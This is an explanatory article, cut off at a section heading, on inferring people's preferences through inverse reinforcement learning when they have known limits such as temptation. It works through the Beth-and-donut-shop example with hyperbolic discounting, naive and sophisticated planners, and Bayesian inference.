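# Inferring What People Want from Choices Shaped by Temptation and Other Known Limits

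## Why a learner needs a model of the person's limits

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone values by watching what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score for each outcome and searches for behaviour that earns a high total, whereas IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for scores that would explain it. Engineers have used IRL to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance and hills, and to train driving software on records of human drivers. Economists use a closely related method to predict how people would respond to untried taxes and prices. All these methods need an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions, usually that people choose the best option apart from random mistakes. This assumption fits badly when people face temptation, especially when they anticipate it and plan around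 it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of Beth, who is walking to a vegetarian cafe. The short road passes a donut shop, and she takes the long road instead. Suppose a route-planning assistant on her phone has a record of the walk and must decide what to suggest tomorrow.

The assistant might treat the detour as a random error and learn nothing from it. It would then suggest the short road, which leads Beth past the donut shop while she is hungry. It might instead conclude that she likes the long road and start lengthening her other errands, even those nowhere near a donut shop. Or it might infer that she takes the detour as a precaution, because she would rather have lunch at the cafe but expects that she would go into the donut shop if she passed it. It would then look for the shortest route that avoids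 the shop, and suggest the short road when the shop is closed.

The assistant can read the walk as a precaution only if it assumes that Beth has a weakness and knows about it. Someone with perfect self-control has no need to avoid donuts, so a learner that assumes perfect self-control can't represent a precaution. It has to explain the walk as either an error or a taste for walking.

### From utilities to a walk, and back

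Researchers usually model problems like Beth's as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the street corners where she might be standing), a set of actions (the directions she can take from each corner) and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a street grid that probability is one or zero, while for a car on ice it is somewhere in between. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The process also has a utility function U(s, a), which measures how much the person values taking action a in state s. Computer scientists usually call it the reward. Beth's utility might be high for arriving at the cafe, lower for arriving at the donut shop, and slightly negative for every block she walks.

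Planning means choosing an action with an eye to what follows it. The expected utility of an action is its immediate utility plus the average utility of what comes after:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person takes there. Many versions also shrink later utilities by a constant factor for each step of delay. A limited person differs from an ideal one in the second term. To work out the value of the short road, Beth has to predict what she will do outside the donut shop, and people can be wrong about their own future behavior.

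A planner computes actions from utilities. Inferring utilities from actions requires a description of how the two are connected, which Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate call a behavioural model in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They list optimality, Boltzmann rationality (also known as softmax choice) and causal entropy maximisation as the three most common. Causal entropy maximisation is closely related to softmax and assumes no more pattern in the choices than the data require. They add that all three models are much simpler than the real relation between what people prefer and what they do.

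Under softmax choice the person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a constant α:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a))

At α = 0, every action is equally likely. As α grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. At values in between, the person makes errors, but worse errors are rarer. Suppose both roads end at the cafe and the long one takes Beth 2 more units of effort. With α = 1, she takes the long road with probability e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.12. With α = 3, she takes it about one time in 400.

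Bayes' rule turns the model around. The learner's belief in a utility function, after seeing an action, is proportional to its earlier belief times the probability of that action under that utility function:

P(U | a) ∝ P(a | U) · P(U)

The learner has two candidates for Beth's preferences, with α fixed at 1. In the first, the long road is 2 units worse than the short one, as before. In the second, Beth enjoys the long road enough to make it 2 units better. The learner starts out 95% confident in the first. A detour has probability 0.12 under the first candidate and 0.88 under the second, so each detour multiplies the odds on the second by about 7.4. After one detour, the learner gives the second candidate a probability of 28%, so an error is still the most likely explanation. That probability rises to 74% after two detours and to over 95% after three. The explanation that Beth takes the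 long road as a precaution gains no probability, because it was never among the candidates.

A model that includes temptation can also explain Beth's choice as a precaution. If she expects the short road to end in donuts, and avoiding that is worth 2 units to her, she takes the long road with probability 0.88, just as she would if she had a taste for walking. Repeated walks therefore raise the probability of both explanations, but the ratio between them stays where the learner's starting beliefs put it. The learner still can't tell which explanation is right from the walks alone, but the richer model includes the right one, so other evidence can pick it out.

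A learner built this way treats Beth as a bounded teacher. It assumes that her actions are worth learning from because she chooses well within her limits of self-control, foresight, knowledge or computation. The learner has to allow for those limits before it infers anything from her route.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Softmax allows for mistakes, but only random ones. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling human investors, separates random errors from behaviour that deviates systematically from the best course. This difference hardly matters for a single choice, but over many choices it determines whether more data will help.

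Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. In an invented example where a day without smoking is worth 1 unit more to her than a day with it, and α is 1, she would smoke on about 27 days in 100 if noise were her only limit. One bad week could mislead a softmax learner, but over a year her smoking rate would settle near 27%, and the learner would infer roughly the right preference, 1 unit in favour of abstaining.

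Suppose instead that a craving makes smoking feel 6 units better at the moment of choice. She now smokes on about 99 days in 100. The learner has no term for craving, so it estimates that she values smoking about 5 units more than not smoking, and a second year of records only increases its confidence in that estimate.

Letting the learner estimate α does not help. For any positive α, softmax gives the more valued option the higher probability, so the learner must infer that the smoker values whatever she does on most days more than the alternative. Changing α alters only how much more she seems to value it.

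Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that the standard model misses systematic dependencies between one action and the next. A random slip this morning doesn't help predict tomorrow's choice, but someone who gave in to a craving this morning will probably give in again. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, which are rules for acting in every situation, and updates them as the person acts, so it can capture consistent deviations in one person's behaviour. This improves prediction, and they explore the method in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. Because the method starts from a reward function that the modeller already knows, however, it can learn the smoker's habit but not what she wants.

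A learner can easily predict someone's behaviour without identifying what they value. If one learner models the smoker as liking cigarettes and another models her as having a craving and a wish to quit, both will correctly predict that she smokes tomorrow. Their predictions match on ordinary days, but the first would help her by keeping cigarettes in stock and the second by keeping them out of the house. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks gets 99% of its predictions right. A system that models the plan but gets a few details wrong can easily score lower, and would then rank below the first if predictive accuracy were the only test.

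A learner could weigh the wish against the habit and conclude that the cigarettes are the better evidence, on the grounds that a wish nobody acts on should not count for much. That is a serious position, but the softmax learner has not weighed the two, since it has no variable that could represent the conflict between them.

A machine that only has to copy the smoker doesn't need a model of her limits, because it can reproduce the smoking along with everything else. But to help her, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out, and it can learn that only from the behavioural model.

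### Where the method came from

Economists were the first to work on inferring preferences from choices. In 1973, Daniel McFadden's work on random utility models gave them a way to do this for single choices among a few options, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in which each one affects the next. This work grew into a field called dynamic discrete choice. Its methods are attractive because the preferences they recover should hold in circumstances nobody has observed, such as a tax rate that a country has never had.

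In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed to computer scientists the problem of extracting the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine picks up a skill from demonstrations, and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also showed that many reward functions fit any one pattern of behaviour, and suggested rules of thumb for choosing among them. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. Meanwhile, the cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed a similar approach in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* as an account of how people understand one another.

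Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows that the two main traditions have since converged on nearly the same equations and the same softmax formula, though they explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economic version, the person optimises perfectly and looks random only because the observer cannot see passing shocks to her preferences. In much of IRL, the person herself chooses randomly, either because she makes errors or because she acts as if she valued some variety for its own sake.

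None of these explanations fits the smoker. In the standard economic model, shocks are independent from one period to the next, so a craving that returns every morning can't be modeled as a shock. It has to be included in her utility, as something she wants.

IRL is now used at a scale where such details affect many people. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, from 2024, used a model with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. For most trips, it is probably accurate enough to assume that people make good choices with some random noise. But a model of this kind would represent a detour like Beth's as a preference for one road over another, or as noise.

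The same formula is also used in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to people's judgements about which of two outputs is better, then train the model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes softmax as the standard model of those judgements, with a fixed number, α, representing how noisy the feedback is overall. This treats departures from the true reward as uniform noise, even when the judges share a bias.

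The most ambitious use of IRL, still only a proposal, is that artificial agents much more powerful than any human might learn human values through it. Steinhardt and Evans, who credit the idea chiefly to Stuart Russell, find it promising but warn of an unusual difficulty. Nobody observes values directly, so a learner can get them wrong even while its predictions look accurate.

Rawat and Rust point out that a program that beats every human at chess is evidence that humans are not perfect optimisers. Yet they find "relatively little work" in either field on inferring the rewards of people with bounded rationality, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from a mistaken belief. They do report some newer work that models human limits, including a model of people for whom attention takes effort.

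## How a person who expects to give in plans a route

Beth's detour makes sense only if what she wants when she sets out differs from what she will want at the donut shop's door. Models of temptation usually explain that difference by how people weigh delay. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 and delay measured in days, an outcome tomorrow counts half as much as the same outcome today, and one 30 days away counts 1/31 as much.

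Suppose someone with k = 1 can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and treat the dollars as utility. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 55 to her today, so she takes the $100. If both payments are instead 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110. But when the 30th day comes, she faces the first choice again and takes the $100. This switch is called a preference reversal. Nine days before the first payment, both sums are worth exactly 10 to her, and after that she prefers the $100.

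The reversal happens because an extra day's delay reduces the money's value to her by less when the day is far away. Waiting a day instead of taking the money now halves its value, while adding a day to a 30-day wait reduces it by only about 3%. A 10% bonus makes up for the 3% loss but not for the halving.

### Why only exponential discounting never reverses

Exponential discounting weights an outcome at delay d by γ^d, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each extra day of delay therefore reduces the value by the same fraction, however long the delay already is. A person with γ = 0.95 waits for the $110 in both versions of the choice, while a person with γ = 0.5 takes the $100 in both. The second person is extremely impatient but never changes her mind, so impatience alone does not produce reversals.

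Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that no other way of discounting by distance has this property. The argument that this way does have it is short. If 1958 counts for the same fraction of 1957 whether a person looks from 1956 or from 1957, the best way to divide her money between those two years is the same from either date, so she keeps to her plan.

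For the other direction, suppose an extra day multiplies value by 0.5 when it starts now and by 0.97 when it starts in a month. If waiting the extra day increases a payment by a factor between 1.03 and 2, she will plan to wait when the earlier payment is a month away, but take the earlier payment once it is available. Some offer will produce this reversal whenever the discount for an extra day depends on how far away that day is. No offer can produce it only if each day reduces value by the same fraction, which means that the weight on a payment d days away is γ^d.

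Strotz's result applies to discounting that depends on how far off an outcome is. People can also care about the date itself. In Strotz's example, he might value a glass of champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. That reason is just as good in August as on the day, so it wouldn't lead him to change his plan.

Exponential discounting also fits people's behavior poorly. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, a year's delay would shrink value to 0.99^365, or about 0.026, of its original size, and he would care some 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. Nobody discounts a year that steeply, so any noticeable impatience over a single day counts against the exponential form.

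The hyperbola may not be the right discount curve. Psychologists proposed it in the 1960s and 1970s to describe how animals respond to delay, and later extended it to humans. Economists mostly use a simpler form, which gives the present a weight of 1 and everything at a later delay d a weight of βδ^d, with β below 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that this form captures the psychology better, because most of the inconsistency comes from favouring the present moment over all later ones, but they concede that little direct evidence compares the two.

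Choices about money are a poor guide to how people feel about delay. Someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more after interest and spend it when she likes, whatever her attitude to delay. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* reports that the hyperbolic pattern appears almost unchanged in tasks that need similar calculations but involve no delay, and that it gets stronger as the tasks get more complex. On that account, the pattern comes from mistakes in valuing delayed payments. The example of $100 and $110 therefore shows how the arithmetic works but is weaker evidence about people. A donut is a better test, because people enjoy it when they eat it.

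### What people expect of their later selves

A discount curve determines what someone prefers at each moment, but her plan also depends on what she thinks she will do later.

A naive person plans as if her present preferences will last, while a sophisticated person predicts how they will change and plans around the change. Strotz called people who fail to notice the conflict between their present and future preferences spendthrifts, and worked out how someone who does notice it should plan. The standard treatment is O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which gives both kinds of person identical preferences and compares what they do, so any difference in behaviour must come from foresight. Evans and colleagues base their definitions on this paper.

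Both kinds of person follow the same rule, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call a perception-perfect strategy. The lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) define it as taking the best action at every point, given one's current preferences and beliefs about one's future behaviour. A person whose beliefs are wrong can follow this rule and still end up somewhere she did not intend to go.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) adds a resolute planner, who picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if her preferences change along the way. In the paper's gym example, buying a membership has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point gives 0. With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which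 beats going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The resolute planner buys the membership and exercises. The naive planner buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. The sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate prove that all three would do the same thing under exponential discounting.

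Real people seem to be partly sophisticated and partly naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that lock money away until December) as evidence of sophistication, because a naive person would see no point in restricting her own choices. But people also keep predicting, wrongly, that they will have the willpower to give up cigarettes or tempting food tomorrow.

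### One change in the recursion

To model Alice and Beth, a naive and a sophisticated walker with the same utilities, Evans and colleagues add the delay d to the usual formula for expected utility:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The person now discounts each action's utility according to its delay, d. This delay is 0 when the person actually takes an action, and it grows by one with each step ahead.

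To predict a′, her next action, she simulates her own next choice, and the two planners run the simulation differently:

- The naive planner simulates the choice at delay d + 1. She asks which option looks best from where she stands now.
- The sophisticated planner simulates the choice at delay 0. She asks which option will look best to her when she gets there.

Everything else is the same. In particular, both planners use delay d + 1 to value what they expect to happen. Beth predicts what she will do at the shop door, but she judges the result by the preferences she has at the start of the walk.

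This one change is enough to cause the detour. Alice expects the short road to take her to lunch at the cafe, because she prefers the cafe from a distance and assumes she still will when she reaches the shop. Beth expects to end up with a donut if she takes the same road. Both expect to reach the cafe by the long road, since it passes nothing tempting. So Alice is only choosing how far to walk to the cafe, while Beth is choosing between a donut and a long walk to the cafe.

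### The walk in numbers

This example again uses k = 1, but measures delay in steps. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is pleasant at first and regretted afterwards. Suppose the donut gives +10 on arrival and −10 one step later. The cafe gives −10 on arrival, because the meal takes some effort to choose and eat, and +20 one step later. Without discounting, the donut's total utility is 0 and the cafe's is 10. Walking adds delay but has no utility of its own.

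The donut shop is 3 steps from the start, on the short road. The cafe is 5 steps away by the short road and 8 by the long one, which goes nowhere near the shop. At the start, the three possible endings are worth:

- Donut: 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50
- Cafe by the short road: −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19
- Cafe by the long road: −10/9 + 20/10 = 0.89

The best of these is the cafe by the short road. But the values change as the walker approaches the shop.

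| Steps to the shop | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe, by the short road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the start) | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0 (the shop door) | 5.00 | 1.67 |

Both options gain value as they come closer, but the donut gains much faster at the end because its pleasure comes a step before its downside. One step before the shop, the donut already has a higher value than the cafe.

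Alice simulates her choice at the shop door using a delay of 3. At that delay, the donut is worth 0.50 and the cafe 1.19, so she expects to walk past the shop. She values the short road at 1.19 and the long one at 0.89, so she takes the short one. Two steps later she changes her mind, and she goes in when she reaches the door, where the donut is worth 5 and the cafe 1.67.

Beth simulates the same choice at a delay of 0. Going in is then worth 5 and passing by is worth 1.67, so she predicts that she would go in. She therefore expects the short road to lead to a donut, which is worth 0.50 to her at the start of the route. The long road is worth 0.89, so she takes it. She uses the values 5 and 1.67 only to predict her later choice. If she valued the short road at 5 when planning, she would set off for the donut at once.

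A resolute walker would take the short road, pass the shop and have lunch at the cafe. Either woman would do the same if she discounted exponentially at a rate that made the cafe the better option. Each option's value at the start would then be γ³ times its value at the shop door, so her ranking could not change on the way and she would have no reason to take the long road.

The example assumes that Beth eats at the cafe once she reaches it. At a delay of 0, the cafe's two payoffs cancel, since −10 + 20/2 = 0. If Beth could stop at the door and reconsider, the donut shop two steps back down the short road would be worth 0.83 to her, and she would turn towards it. A detour therefore protects her only if it takes her to a point where she can no longer change her mind.

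They also leave out random error. The gap between Beth's two roads is only 0.39. Under softmax choice, if noise affected only her choice of road, she would take the long one about 60% of the time with α = 1 and 98% of the time with α = 10. Discounting shrinks the differences between distant outcomes, so the same α produces more mistakes about where to walk than about whether to eat a donut at the door.

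The detour does not depend on the exact shape of the hyperbola. In the economists' version, with β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the cafe is worth 4 at the start by either road and the donut is worth 0. At the shop door the donut is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the cafe is still worth 4. Beth again takes the long road. Alice is indifferent between the roads, so if she dislikes walking even slightly, she takes the short one and ends up in the shop. She changes her mind only at the door, rather than a step before the shop as she does with the hyperbola.

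### When the detour disappears

Even if Beth has a weakness for donuts and accurately predicts that she will give in, she will take a detour only if the value she places on the cafe is within a certain range and the long road is short enough to be worth taking.

Suppose first that she likes the cafe more. If its later payoff rises from 20 to 34, the cafe is worth −10/3 + 34/4 = 5.17 at the shop door, just above the donut's 5. She correctly predicts that she would walk past the shop, so she takes the short road. She would walk past for any payoff above 33.3. A smaller k has a similar effect. With the original payoffs and k = 0.4, the donut is worth 2.86 at the door and the cafe 3.54, so she would again walk past. In this model, walking past takes no effort if she prefers the cafe when she reaches the door, and she goes in if she doesn't.

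If she likes the cafe less, she skips the detour for the opposite reason. With a later payoff below about 16.1, lunch by the long road is worth less to her at the start than the donut's 0.50, so she has no wish to avoid the donut shop and heads for it.

The length of the long road matters in the same way. When it is 16 steps long, the cafe is worth 0.52 to Beth from the start, and she still makes the detour. At 17 steps, the cafe is worth just under 0.50, and she takes the short road to the donut. She then follows exactly the same path as Alice, even though Alice set out for the cafe and Beth for the donut.

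Without the long road, Beth gives up on the cafe from the beginning. The street map that Evans and colleagues use has a second branch of the donut shop, slightly closer to the start. If this branch is 2 steps away in another direction, its donut is worth 0.83 at the start. Beth goes there, since she would end up with a donut anyway and this one is sooner. Alice passes up the nearer donut because she thinks she is on her way to the cafe, then eats the same kind of donut a step later. If the long road were open, Beth would still choose the cafe, which she values at 0.89.

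Beth's foresight made her give in earlier. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that this effect is general in their 1999 model, where a person must do something once and can only decide each day whether to do it now. Sophisticated people always act at least as soon as naive ones because they expect less from waiting. Whether acting sooner helps them depends on what they are putting off.

In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins works through a case of each kind, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In the first, a person can watch one film: an OK one today with a utility of 6, a good one next week with 10, or a great one in two weeks with 16. Today the great film is worth 8 to him, so if he is naive he waits for it. Next week he prefers the good film, at 10 against 8, and watches that. If he is sophisticated, he knows today that he won't hold out for the great film. He compares 6 for the OK film with 5 for the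 good one and watches the OK film, which gives him 4 units less utility than he would have got if he were naive.

In the second case, he owes a library fine of $10 if he pays today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. If he is naive, he plans to pay $15 next week, but then puts it off again and pays $25. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would put it off again, so he pays $10 today.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people are always better off with accurate beliefs when the unpleasant part comes first, as with the fine. When the pleasant part comes first, accurate beliefs can seriously harm even someone with a slight bias towards the present. She knows that she will give in near the end, so holding out just before then is less worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to today. Beth avoids this only because the long road offers her something better than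 giving in early.

In the intermediate case, a person knows her weakness but underestimates it. Suppose Beth's real k is 1, but she believes it will be 0.4 at the shop door. She forecasts that she will value the cafe at 3.54 and the donut at 2.86 when she gets there, so she takes the short road. At the door, the donut is actually worth 5 to her and the cafe 1.67, and she goes in, just as Alice did. Partial knowledge of her weakness helps Beth only if the k she predicts is above about 0.46, which is high enough for her to foresee giving in and take the long road.

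### The best plan she will actually follow

At the start of the walk, Beth would most like to take the short road to the cafe for lunch. She can't carry out that plan, because her preferences will have changed by the time she reaches the shop door. Strotz described this problem as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", and called the solution consistent planning. Beth has two such plans, the donut at 0.50 and the long road at 0.89. The long road is the better of the two, and thinking more clearly wouldn't give her a better option.

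The detour is still worse than what a resolute walker gets. By Beth's own valuation at the start, the short road to the cafe is worth 1.19, and the detour is worth 0.30 less. It also gets her to lunch three steps later. Someone with the same utilities and no reversals would never take the long road, so by that person's standard it is a mistake. Whether the detour is optimal depends not only on the utilities but also on whether Beth's future choices count as options she can pick or as facts she has to plan around.

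The 0.30 is also the most utility, measured at the start, that Beth would give up for a way to bind herself on the short road, such as a friend who would walk with her and refuse to stop. Strotz calls this second strategy precommitment and admits that he used it himself when he chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Beth chooses the detour by consistent planning, but it also works as a commitment because it keeps her too far from the shop to be tempted.

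Strotz found it puzzling that people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that a person who isn't sure what she will want or what will be available has a reason to keep her options open. The long road has this drawback too, because if the cafe is closed, Beth won't find out until she is 8 steps into her walk.

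## Reading preferences back from the detour

A learner given only Beth's route has to work out from it how much she likes the cafe, how steeply she discounts and whether she foresees her own weakness, all of which affect where she walks. Evans and colleagues infer all three together. Their learner calculates how likely each of a large set of possible walkers would be to take the observed route, and gives more weight to those who would probably have taken it.

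Five components define a possible walker, written θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α):

- p(s) is what she believes about the world, such as the probability that a shop is open.
- U is her utility function.
- Y is her type. She may not discount at all, or she may be a naive or a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter.
- k is her discount constant.
- α is the softmax constant, which sets how often she makes random errors.

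Bayes' rule then applies to the whole bundle:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the softmax probabilities of each step she took. The second is the learner's starting belief. Evans and colleagues give each component an independent uniform distribution over a limited range, so the learner begins with no view about whether people who like vegetarian food are also impatient.

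Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan argue in their online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* that false beliefs can't replace the type as the explanation for every odd choice. Their example is Fred, who smokes every day, has tried to quit several times and knows all about the health effects. Beliefs in this kind of model change only in response to observations, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him any new evidence about the world. So a brief belief that smoking is good for him, dropped once he has finished the cigarette, can't explain why he smokes.

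### Running the planner inside the learner

Evans and colleagues wrote their walkers as short programs in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models. One function makes the softmax choice, and a second calculates the expected utilities used in that choice. Those utilities depend on what the walker will do next, so the second function calls the first for the following step, and the two keep calling each other until the walk ends.

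The program generates walks, and the learner searches for settings that would have produced the observed one. Evans and colleagues do this by enumeration. They limit each continuous quantity to a finite set of values, run the planner for every combination, and add up the results. The answer is exact for the chosen grid of values, and the program stores intermediate results so that it never solves the same stretch of road twice for the same walker.

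Enumeration makes it easy to add a new limit, because a modeller only has to change the planner, not the inference. But the learner has to solve a planning problem for every possible walker, and ten values for each of six unknowns make a million walkers. That is manageable on a small street grid but not feasible on a city map. The book's examples still run in a web browser, although WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, according to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*.

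### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose the learner knows everything about Beth except how good she feels after lunch at the cafe. The later payoff of +20 in the running example becomes an unknown x, and the rest stays the same: k = 1, the donut gives +10 and then −10, and the cafe gives −10 and then x. We ignore random error for now.

Beth's detour implies that x is between the two limits worked out earlier. It must be above about 16.1, or she would head for the donut (−10/9 + x/10 has to exceed 0.50), and below about 33.3, or she would expect to walk past the shop (−10/3 + x/4 has to stay under 5). Without discounting, the donut's payoffs add up to 0 and the cafe's to x − 10, so the learner can conclude that Beth prefers the cafe by about 6.1 to 23.3 units.

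Beth took the longer road to the cafe because she expected to stop for a donut on the shorter one. If she had liked the cafe enough, she would have expected to walk past the donuts and taken the shorter road. Her detour therefore puts a ceiling on how much she likes the cafe, even though people usually go further for things they like more.

If she had walked straight past the donut shop, the learner would know only that x is above 33.3. She would take that route whether she liked the cafe slightly more than that or a hundred times more. In this example, a person who sometimes needs precautions reveals more about the strength of her preference than one who never does.

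Further walks can narrow the range. If Beth still took the long road when it was 12 steps long, x would have to be above 17.8. If she also took the 8-step detour to avoid a weaker donut (+6, then −6), she must have expected to give in even to that, so x would have to be below 25.3.

These limits come from assuming that the learner knows k. Each value of k gives a different range:

| k | Lowest x that produces a detour | Highest x that produces a detour |
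|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 16.1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 60.7 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 118.4 |

The ceiling on x depends heavily on k, because someone who discounts steeply can love the cafe and still be unable to pass the shop. If k is known only to lie between 0.5 and 2, x could be anything from 14.7 to 60.7. If k could be any positive number, there would be no ceiling.

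The floor is much more stable, approaching 10 as k approaches zero and never going above 18.75, however large k becomes. At x = 10 the cafe and the donut have the same total utility, so the learner can be sure that every sophisticated walker who takes this detour prefers the cafe overall, but has little idea by how much.

Evans and colleagues found the same dependence when they plotted their learner's beliefs about the cafe's utility against k. The plausible combinations are those in which the utility and k balance each other.

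### How strongly one walk points to foresight

The learner also has to work out which type of walker it is watching. Fix x at 20 again and set α to 10, with noise affecting only the choice of road. Give equal starting probabilities to three types: sophisticated, naive, and a consistent walker who discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per step. (The consistent type in the paper doesn't discount, but neither version ever reverses a preference.)

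The sophisticated walker takes the long road with probability 0.98, as before. The naive walker expects to reach the cafe by either road and prefers the short one, so she takes the long road only by mistake, with probability 0.047. The consistent walker values the cafe at 4.72 by the short road and 3.44 by the long one, and takes the long road by mistake about three times in a million.

Since the starting probabilities are equal, the probability that Beth is sophisticated is

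0.98 / (0.98 + 0.047 + 0.000003) ≈ 0.95

The naive type has almost all of the remaining 5% probability. Observing one detour multiplies the odds of sophistication over naivety by 21, and observing a second would raise the probability of sophistication to 0.998.

This result depends on how much randomness the learner expects in people's choices. With α = 1, the three types take the long road with probabilities 0.60, 0.43 and 0.22, and the probability of sophistication after one detour is only 0.48. The more random the learner expects choices to be, the less evidence a single detour gives of planning.

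It also depends on fixing x at a value that fits the sophisticated explanation. A learner that doesn't know x has to consider x and the type together. The table gives the probability of a detour for each combination on a small grid, with k = 1 and α = 10.

| x | Sophisticated | Naive | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.047 | under 0.001 |
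| 25 | 1.00 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 35 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 40 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

If all 21 combinations start out equally likely, the learner divides each entry by the sum of all the entries to get each combination's new probability. Adding up the first column gives a probability of 0.91 that Beth is sophisticated. Adding up the rows for 20, 25 and 30 gives a probability of 0.86 that x is one of those values, up from 0.43 before the walk. Most of the remaining probability is on x = 15, where the long road is only slightly worse than the donut and either type might take it by mistake.

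This is joint inference on a very small scale. The learner uses a single sum to infer Beth's preferences and whether she is sophisticated at the same time, and the result includes how the two depend on each other. If Beth later turned out to be naive, the most likely value of x would change to 15.

### Other reasons to take the long road

Beth may simply like the long road. A consistent walker would choose it over the short one only if her enjoyment of it were worth more than 1.28 units. If it were worth 1.67 units, she would take the long road 98% of the time, as often as the sophisticated walker does. The learner can't distinguish these two explanations by watching the same walk again.

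She may also have a false belief. Evans and colleagues put a closed noodle shop on the long road and didn't tell the learner whether the walker knew it was closed. A walker who wanted noodles and thought the shop was open would take the long road, find the shop shut and carry on to the cafe. Her route would look just like Beth's.

To infer how much a walker likes noodles, the learner also has to form a view about whether she expected the noodle shop to be open. Suppose the shop is 4 steps along the long road and a consistent walker gets utility n on arriving. If she is certain that it is open, she takes the long road for any n above 7.2. If she thinks the chance is 50%, n has to be above 9.2, and at 10% it has to be above 24.8. If she knows the shop is closed, n has no effect on her route, so the walk provides no evidence about n.

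New observations can separate the three explanations if they change one reason for the detour and leave the others in place:

| Why she took the long road | Route when she knows the donut shop is shut | Route when she knows the noodle shop is shut |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid temptation | Short | Long |
| She likes the road | Long | Long |
| She expected noodles | Long | Short |

The most useful test of whether the detour is a precaution is to watch the walker on a day when the donut shop is closed. With nothing to avoid, the sophisticated walker values the short road at 1.19 and the long one at 0.89, so she takes the short road with probability 0.95. A walker who prefers the long road by 1.67 units takes the short one with probability 0.02. Seeing her take the short road once on such a day would therefore multiply the odds that the detour is a precaution, rather than a preference for the long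 road, by about 48.

The test works only if she knows about the closure before she chooses a road. If she finds out at the shop door, her route that day still reflects her fear of an open shop.

Her later trips may show whether she took the detour for noodles. After walking to the noodle shop once, she knows it is closed, so a second detour is hard to explain by noodles unless she thinks the shop might have reopened. Trips when the shop is open are also a good test, because someone who came for noodles would go in. If she likes the road, she should also take it on errands to other places, including those with no donut shop nearby.

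A naive walker may also take the long road by accident. Repeating the walk will usually show that she is naive, but closing the long road is a more direct test if the town has the second branch of the donut shop, 2 steps from the start. Without this safe route, a sophisticated walker goes to that branch with probability 0.97, and a naive walker with probability 0.03.

Adding that branch also weakens the evidence from the original detour. With three places to go, the sophisticated walker chooses the long road only 63% of the time, because the near donut is worth 0.83 to her and lunch by the long road is worth only slightly more. After one detour, the probability that Beth is sophisticated is now 0.93 instead of 0.95.

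### Why Alice has to walk past a donut shop

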